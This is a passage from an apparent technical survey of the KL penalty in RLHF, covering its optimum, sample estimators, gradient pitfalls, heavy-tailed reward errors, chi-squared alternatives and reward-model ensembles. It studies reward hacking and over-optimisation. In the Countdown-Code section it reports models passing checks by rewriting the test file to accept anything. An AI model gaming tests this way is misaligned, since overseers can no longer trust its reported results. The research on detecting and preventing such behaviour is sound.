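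With a strong penalty, training mostly shifts probability from A to B, which is a real improvement. C's probability also grows, but it starts so low that the increase hardly matters. The formula multiplies C's baseline probability by e^(5/β) before rescaling, a factor of 12 when β is 2, 148 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.5. C becomes more probable than B once β drops below about 0.67.

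The true reward is highest, at 0.51, when β is about 1.5. Halving β from 2 to 1 lowers the true reward by only 0.07, but halving β again to 0.5 lowers it by 2.04. The learned reward rises each time β is reduced, so a developer who could see only the learned reward would prefer the worst policy in the table.

A policy that always gives B would have a true reward of 1 and is only 0.92 nats from the baseline. No value of β produces this policy, because the reward model scores C above B. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward responses with high learned reward, but doesn't change which responses those are.

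### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the penalty changes the kind of problem training solves. Without it, the optimal policy gives only the response with the highest reward, or a few if several tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. For example, a model trained to write poems would do best by writing the same top-scoring poem every time.

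With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which describes how to update probabilities given evidence. The baseline is the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), the factor e^(r/β) represents the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior (the updated probabilities).

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and β is 1. The factor e^(r/β) is then equal to that probability. If the baseline gives two responses equally often, and they are inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the optimal policy gives them 75% and 25% of the time. This is exactly the baseline conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares both factors, as if the same evidence had arrived twice from independent sources, and the split becomes 90% to 10%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes β as controlling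 the strength of the update, with a strong penalty producing only a modest one.

Training approximates the posterior by adjusting the policy to reduce KL(π ‖ π\*). Korbak and colleagues consider the main benefit of this view to be separating two kinds of failure. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward is wrong, or training may fail to reach the right target. Response C is an example of the first kind. Its prior odds are about one in a thousand, but when β is 0.5 the false evidence in its favour outweighs them.

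Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is a good framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This is mostly a disagreement about how to describe the method, since the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions of the penalised objective lead to the same policy. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β and does not yet explain why the learned reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training.

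The formula gives only weak assurance of variety. Every response that the baseline can produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be negligible. At a β of 0.1 in the three-response example, the optimal policy would give B about once in 600 trillion attempts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty merely opposes it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

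### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too many to calculate. The GPT-2 model used by Ziegler and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Training programs therefore estimate the sum from sampled responses. The policy generates a response, and the program runs both the policy and the baseline over it to get each model's probability for every token. It then adds up

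ln π(token) − ln π₀(token)

across the response. The average of this total over many responses is the KL divergence, but the figure for a single response can be far from the average, or even negative.

Programs commonly use three versions of the estimate, called K1, K2 and K3. Let ρ be the baseline's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The table applies the three formulas to the earlier two-response model, treating each response as a single token. The policy starts at 50/50 and moves to 60/40, then 90/10.

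| Estimate | Formula | 60/40: if A, if B | 60/40: average | 90/10: if A, if B | 90/10: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −ln ρ | 0.182, −0.223 | 0.020 | 0.588, −1.609 | 0.368 |
| K2 | (ln ρ)²/2 | 0.017, 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.173, 1.295 | 0.285 |
| K3 | ρ − 1 − ln ρ | 0.016, 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.143, 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true KL divergences are 0.020 and 0.368 nats. K1 is right on average but noisy. K3 adds ρ − 1 to K1, a term that averages zero and cancels most of the noise when the policy is close to the baseline. K2 also has little noise near the baseline, but its average is too low when the policy is further away.

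### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the KL divergence can still produce the wrong penalty. Adjusting the policy requires the gradient of the KL divergence, which is how fast it changes as the policy's probabilities change. These probabilities both appear inside the logarithm and determine how often each response occurs.

Training programs apply the KL penalty either to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, explains that PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and judges each one against the rest of the group. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss instead.

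When the KL estimate is in the loss, software computes its gradient with the sampled responses held fixed, so it misses how the policy changes the frequency of each response. When the estimate is in the reward, the software captures that effect but misses the policy's direct effect on the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that putting an estimate in the loss usually does not give the correct gradient, and that several popular open-source projects put it there.

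Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with rewards from a verifier. The last column of the table gives their results, and the other columns give the average slope for the two-response model as the probability of A rises. A positive slope pushes the policy back towards the baseline.

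| Estimate and place | Slope at 60/40 | Slope at 90/10 | Training, as Shah and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct slope | 0.41 | 2.20 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.41 | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.01 | −2.25 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.42 | 4.44 | Stable |

K1 in the reward is correct because the direct effect it misses averages to zero. For the same reason, K1 in the loss applies no penalty and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the baseline. In the experiments, K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1.

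GRPO uses K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that its gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The two divergences are almost the same when the policy is near the baseline. Further away, the intended penalty is large when the policy often gives responses that the baseline rarely gives, while the swapped one is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the baseline often gives.

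The swapped penalty has a different optimum:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with β at 1, this formula gives the overrated response C a probability of 78%, compared with 8% under the intended penalty. A developer could therefore choose β sensibly and still get far more of the strange response than the usual formula predicts.

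This matters more when the model is far from the baseline. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a small KL divergence, K3 in the loss and the correct slope gave similar rewards at the same distance. They then trained the smaller model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from that target. The correct slope steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

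Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward gave better final results than K3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model was a relative 6% more accurate on mathematics and 19% more accurate on college science questions, which it had not trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. A smaller β gave better results with both versions. These experiments used a reliable verifier, so they measure the effect of the slope on learning, not on reward hacking.

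Another error comes from reusing responses. A training program often generates a large batch of responses and updates the policy several times on them, so the later updates use responses from an older policy. To correct for this, the program has to weight each token by the current policy's probability divided by the older one's. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the older one gave it 10%, the token should count double. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO's KL penalty lacks this weight.

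Programs also often calculate the penalty's gradient separately for each token, ignoring how one token affects the KL divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos found that accounting for this effect reduced the KL divergence faster in their imitation experiment.

Researchers have found more use for K2 as they have learned about these problems. Its value is biased, but its slope in the loss is correct when the responses come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes combining K3's value with K2's slope. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 because its method makes one estimate for a whole response, which can make K3 extremely large. If the baseline's log-probability for a response is 10 higher than the policy's, K3 is about 22,000 and K2 is 50.

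### A fixed β or a KL target

The simplest choice is to keep β fixed during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summarisation. But they noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the baseline, which made the policies hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

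error = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. If a policy with a target of 6 nats has a KL of 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats, the error would be 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. Even at this maximum rate, β takes about 35 updates to double, so one noisy measurement has little effect.

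A target makes the final distance from the baseline more predictable, but someone still has to choose the target. In the three-response example, a target of 0.39 nats corresponds to a β of 1, and a target of 5.6 nats to a β of 0.5. A controller also lowers β whenever the distance is below the target, so the policy may move further from the baseline even where the extra learned reward is small.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, used PPO with a per-token KL penalty in the reward. Its developers also added a term that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. In the notation of Lambert's textbook, the full objective was

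expected learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average of ln π(ordinary text),

where γ sets the strength of the extra term. The developers added it because the model had become worse at some public language benchmarks. The KL penalty measures only how the policy responds to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it gives no direct protection to abilities that those prompts do not exercise.

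### Which current systems keep the penalty

According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. The penalty usually measures distance from the supervised baseline, but it can also measure distance from an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Wide use doesn't show that the penalty improves the true reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every penalty strength tested.

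Developers who train with verifiers often drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, calls this common practice and says that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates and did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two other large projects that trained reasoning models without it. One of them argued that a large divergence from the initial model need not be suppressed if it improves reasoning.

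One of the original reasons for the KL penalty is that a reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses. This reason is weaker with a verifier that compares final answers, because it works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar responses. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the baseline on every response.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the penalty when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The optimal policy multiplies the baseline's probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of passing answers stay the same. As the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the baseline restricted to passing answers. Without the penalty, all policies that always pass are equally good, including one that gives the same passing answer every time.

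The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on how hard the problem is. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy passes 99.98% of the time on a problem the baseline passes 20% of the time, but only about 2% of the time on one the baseline passes once in a million attempts. This gives some support to the complaint that the penalty is too conservative, since it restricts the policy most where the baseline very rarely gives good answers.

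*LORE* (2025), which describes a model that judges the relevance of search results, gives another reason to drop the penalty. The model's developers first fine-tuned it on enough example answers to establish its format and style of reasoning. They believed a KL penalty would then mainly stop it from finding better reasoning.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) falls between these approaches. It keeps GRPO's penalty but adds the missing weight for responses from an older policy. It reports that different subjects benefited from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in areas such as mathematics.

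Some teams keep the penalty to stabilize training, even when they trust the reward. Large training systems often generate responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old, because waiting for the newest version would leave hardware idle. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles using responses from copies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. With a β of only 0.005, either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized training where it was otherwise unstable.

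*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit when rewards are sparse. Without a penalty, GRPO's error rate rose during training, and a penalty with a β of 0.04 prevented this increase. The experiment trained models from scratch and had no supervised baseline, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest responses. The result shows that limiting each round of updates can help, but not that a policy has to stay near its original baseline.

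The penalty does not always prevent collapse either. In an experiment in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward crashed to zero after about 900 steps despite a KL penalty and the use of fresh responses from the current policy for every update. The proposed explanation is that the penalty limits the average distance from the baseline but does not remove the occasional sample that causes a very large update. The experiment tried only one value of β, and a stronger penalty did delay or prevent collapse in a related method.

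## Judging what the KL penalty guarantees

Developers use a KL penalty partly because they hope the learned reward will stay accurate while the policy stays close to its supervised baseline. How far this holds depends on the size and pattern of the reward model's errors, and on how good the baseline is.

### The penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained the policy with several penalty strengths, and the gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence at every strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on that curve, much like stopping an unpenalised run sooner.

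The penalty did raise the learned reward at any given KL divergence. A plausible reason is that it discourages changes that increase divergence without increasing the learned reward, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do increase it. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. The team therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

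If this result holds generally, a KL penalty is no safer than stopping early, and choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also complicates the comparison because it limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the baseline even when β is zero. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

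### What a small KL divergence permits

As calculated earlier, a policy that always gives a response with a baseline probability of 1 in 1,000 is 6.9 nats from the baseline. The 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for positive sentiment would let a policy always give a response that the baseline gives once in 22,000 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a class of responses, such as abuse. Any particular abusive response may be extremely unlikely, but the minimum KL divergence needed to always write abuse depends on how often the baseline writes abuse of any kind.

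Occasional bad behaviour costs much less. If the policy gives the 1-in-1,000 response a share α of the time and otherwise behaves like the baseline, the divergence is

KL = α × ln(α/0.001) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/0.999).

This is 0.37 nats when α is 10%, and 0.014 nats when α is 1%. Averaging over prompts can also hide behaviour that occurs on only a few of them. A policy that always gives such a response on one prompt in a hundred, and matches the baseline on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.07 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

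### When errors are heavy-tailed

Such a change improves the training objective only if the reward model scores the rare response highly enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, examines what happens when these scores have no practical upper limit. It treats the learned reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions, which are light-tailed.

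The paper's first theorem is that if the baseline's learned reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average learned reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and lowering the probabilities of all other rewards in proportion. The average reward then increases by at least about c, because the policy gets a reward above t with probability c/t.

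Suppose that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t of at least 1. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the construction raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats.

The actual gain is about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution. Raising the threshold makes the same gain cheaper:

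| Threshold t | Baseline chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL, nats | Gain in average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |

A second theorem shows that when rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence limits the average reward, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. For example, if the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 10 nats of KL divergence and increase the average reward by only about 10.

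These results apply to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can raise the probability of each text according to its reward. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while their true reward stays close to the baseline's. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the model need not end up worse than the baseline.

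The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The team thinks that under an ordinary penalty the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and that this might still improve the true reward. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or steering it towards a target. Under a cap, a policy can get a higher learned reward by making its exploits more extreme and giving up quality to stay within the limit.

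A bounded reward rules out the problem. Developers can clip rewards to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error. For instance, if a large loss and a ruinous one both fell below the range, a trading program would receive the same reward for each and would not learn to distinguish them.

### Light-tailed errors and the question of independence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also has a favourable result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average true reward without limit.

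The reason is that the factor e^(reward/β) in the optimal policy splits in two:

e^(true reward/β) × e^(error/β).

When the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so the distribution of true reward changes exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The errors account for some of the KL divergence but do not shift the policy towards worse responses.

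The team tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model did too, but its scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

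Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in the true reward and the error would rarely cancel out. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and two models are a small sample.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. The theorem predicts no over-optimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open models did not.

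One of the paper's examples shows how little the errors need to depend on true reward for optimization to fail. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But among responses with a learned reward above 6, mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. Even with a higher threshold, the average true reward cannot exceed 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the average approaches 1 because the better responses within the mediocre group need smaller errors to pass the threshold.

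### The case for a chi-squared penalty

KL divergence treats rare responses leniently because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = (average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses) − 1.

The difference is large for the response with a baseline probability of 1 in 1,000:

| How often the policy gives it | KL, nats | χ² |
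|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

Chi-squared divergence is useful in theory because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any quantity f, moving from the baseline to the policy changes the average of f by at most

(standard deviation of f under the baseline) × √χ².

If f is the reward model's error, developers can estimate its standard deviation from baseline responses and use it to limit how far the errors can mislead them elsewhere. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent of quality, but their variance must be finite.

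Laidlaw and colleagues use this inequality to derive a lower bound on the true reward. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over baseline responses, and let r be the correlation between them. The learned reward is then r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. The policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², so

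true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the learned reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. A policy that always gave the 1-in-1,000 response would need a learned gain of more than 19 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

The bound is too loose at the KL divergences that RLHF policies usually reach. An average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm, so χ² + 1 is at least e^KL. The summariser of Stiennon and colleagues is 14 nats from its baseline, so its χ² is at least 1.2 million. If r is 0.8, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 650 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. The theorem therefore supports the choice of penalty in principle, but it does not guarantee that a policy like this one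 is better than its baseline.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the true reward with a gold reward model. The baseline scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs. Either penalty was clearly better than none, but the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. They also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which developers normally cannot see. The chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which makes its coefficient easier to set.

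When a policy acts over many steps, the choice of what to penalise can matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the learned reward counted the cost of insulin, so the policy gave slightly less at each step. Each action stayed close to the baseline's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities did not improve on the baseline. Penalising changes in visit counts, which also reflect the states a policy reaches, gave much better results with either divergence. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, but they can differ for systems that use tools or hold long conversations.

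### How chi-squared changes the optimum

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implied reward of a response is β × ln(π/π₀), plus a constant for each prompt. They replace this with

β × (π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀)),

which corresponds to a penalty of β × (KL + χ²/2). With a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's baseline probability by up to about e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

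The three-response example from the previous section shows the effect. Response B is the best. Response C is bad, but the reward model overrates it, and the baseline gives it one time in 1,000.

| β | Probability of C, KL alone | True reward, KL alone | Probability of C, combined | True reward, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.43 | 0.4% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 86% | −1.61 | 0.8% | 0.62 |
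| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −2.00 | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | −2.00 | 40% | −0.19 |

The highest true reward is about 0.51 with the KL penalty and 0.90 with the combined penalty. The combined penalty lets the policy move most of its probability to B, which is already common, before C becomes a serious problem. It still fails if β is too small, and it would help less if C were common under the baseline, as agreeable or wordy answers often are.

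Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their method comes close to matching any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well. With n comparisons, the shortfall from such a policy is at most a constant times

√((1 + χ²)/n),

where χ² is that policy's divergence from the baseline. Matching a policy with a χ² of 3 therefore takes about four times as many comparisons as matching the baseline. For DPO and similar methods, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so a few untested responses can spoil it.

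They illustrate this with an example in which the baseline gives a safe response half the time and two rare responses, one excellent and one bad, with probability 1/(2n) each. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in n comparisons, and the learner may then mistake the bad one for the excellent one. If it does, with n = 1,000 and a β of 0.05, the KL optimum gives the bad response 96% of the time. With a β of about 0.03, the combined penalty keeps that figure below 1%.

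The guarantee assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out a bias towards confident or flattering answers that raters share. It also requires a bounded reward and a network that can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the ideal penalty weight β depends on quantities that developers do not know.

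### When the baseline is flawed

All these penalties rest on the assumption that staying close to the baseline is safe. Two studies of training with imperfect verifiers examine what happens when the baseline already makes the mistakes that the verifier accepts.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The baseline was right 44% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems.

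The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the relative frequencies of passing answers, so it preserves that 12.8% at every β. If a baseline gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the accepted wrong one 10% of the time, a policy that learns to pass every time while keeping this ratio will be wrong 20% of the time.

Actual training departed from this prediction because the problems share the model's parameters. When the verifier accepted a particular wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer, and the effect carried over to the one where it was accepted. Training with little or no penalty reduced the wrong share of accepted answers by about 10 percentage points and reached an accuracy of 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled the reduction, and accuracy fell to 0.821. Most of this loss came from keeping the baseline's mix of right and wrong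 accepted answers. With that mix, even a policy that always passed the verifier would have been right only about 87% of the time.

When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, however, a larger learning rate raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong by 60 percentage points, so staying near the baseline's mix would have been better. A KL penalty helps only when the baseline's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. The model had about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect would be in large models.

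*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how such mistakes enter a baseline. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but could also edit the file that tests the answer. The team collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test to accept anything.

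When the team trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. Several of the others also cheated when the team fine-tuned them on the o4-mini examples before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated more than 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. In another test with 2,000 examples, three smaller models generally started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples contained cheating than when 5% did.

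The team then removed every cheating example from the supervised data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems correctly, the best result of any safeguard they tried. The published training settings list no KL coefficient, so the experiment doesn't directly test the penalty, but it suggests that cleaning the supervised data can prevent a problem that a KL penalty might preserve.

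Even a little contamination can weaken a KL penalty. If the baseline cheats 1.2% of the time, a policy that always cheats is only 4.4 nats away, compared with 13.8 nats if the baseline cheats once in a million times. Removing the bad examples can therefore make the same penalty more effective. This was easy here because a program could check every example against the original problem. For goals that are hard to write down, people would have to find the bad examples themselves, and could miss the same faults they miss when comparing responses.

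### What the penalty provides

One guarantee needs no assumptions about the reward model. If a policy is K nats from its baseline, and the baseline produces some class of responses with probability q, the policy produces that class with probability at most

(K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, a class of responses with a baseline probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 12%. At 14 nats the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The guarantee is only as accurate as the measurement of K, and it applies only to the prompts used to measure it.

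A guarantee about the true reward requires assumptions about the errors. If the reward model's errors over baseline responses are normal with standard deviation s, the square-root bound on gains applies to the errors too:

true gain ≥ learned gain − s × √(2K).

This holds even if the errors depend on quality. At 14 nats, the errors can account for at most 5.3s of the learned gain, a far tighter limit than the chi-squared bound gives at that distance. But the tighter limit depends on errors staying close to normal for responses so rare that developers have probably never seen one. With heavy-tailed errors, no such limit exists.

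Neither bound rules out over-optimisation, because the true reward can still fall when the possible error exceeds the gain in learned reward. If the errors are also independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves the optimal policy, but experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that real reward models do not meet this condition. Developers who cannot show that their reward model meets it still have to measure the true reward to choose β, as they would to decide when to stop training.

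## Adding safeguards beyond the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Chi-squared penalties and cleaner supervised data, both discussed in the previous section, help with some of them. Researchers have also tested safeguards that change the reward model, the comparisons it learns from, how training uses its scores, or when training stops.

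### Ensembles of reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can give similar scores to ordinary responses but different scores to strange ones. To use these differences as a warning, developers train an ensemble of reward models, score every response with all of them and combine the scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them: the average, the lowest score (the "worst case"), and a variance-penalised score,

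average − w × variance,

where w sets how heavily disagreement counts. The invented scores below show why the choice matters.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalised, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.01 |

Training a policy on the average would reward the nonsense more than the good answer, because one large mistake outweighs four accurate scores. The other two methods give the good answer a higher score.

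Coste and colleagues labelled comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The researchers saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score, but they did see it when they used the average score with noisy labels.

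PPO was harder to control, because without a KL penalty the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger than the ensemble did (a β of 0.2), and its policy ended up considerably worse.

Four or five ensemble members were enough in these tests. Training them takes fairly little compute because they can all start from the same pretrained network, but every response needs four or five scores instead of one. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says ensembles may need quite a lot of compute for large language models.

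**Errors that ensemble members share.** *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles on comparisons made by people and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

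Reward models with the same pretraining shared more of their mistakes and tended to overrate each other's choices, so ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above a baseline summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Pretraining every member separately takes far more compute. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles with shared pretraining.

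In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, separately pretrained ensembles also achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence. Over-optimisation still occurred in many runs with ensembles that shared their pretraining, and with separately pretrained ensembles when the reward models were small.

No ensemble helped when all its members made the same mistake. About 8% of the assistant replies in the comparison data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for error but also gave the reader less information. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate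 in the same wrong way.

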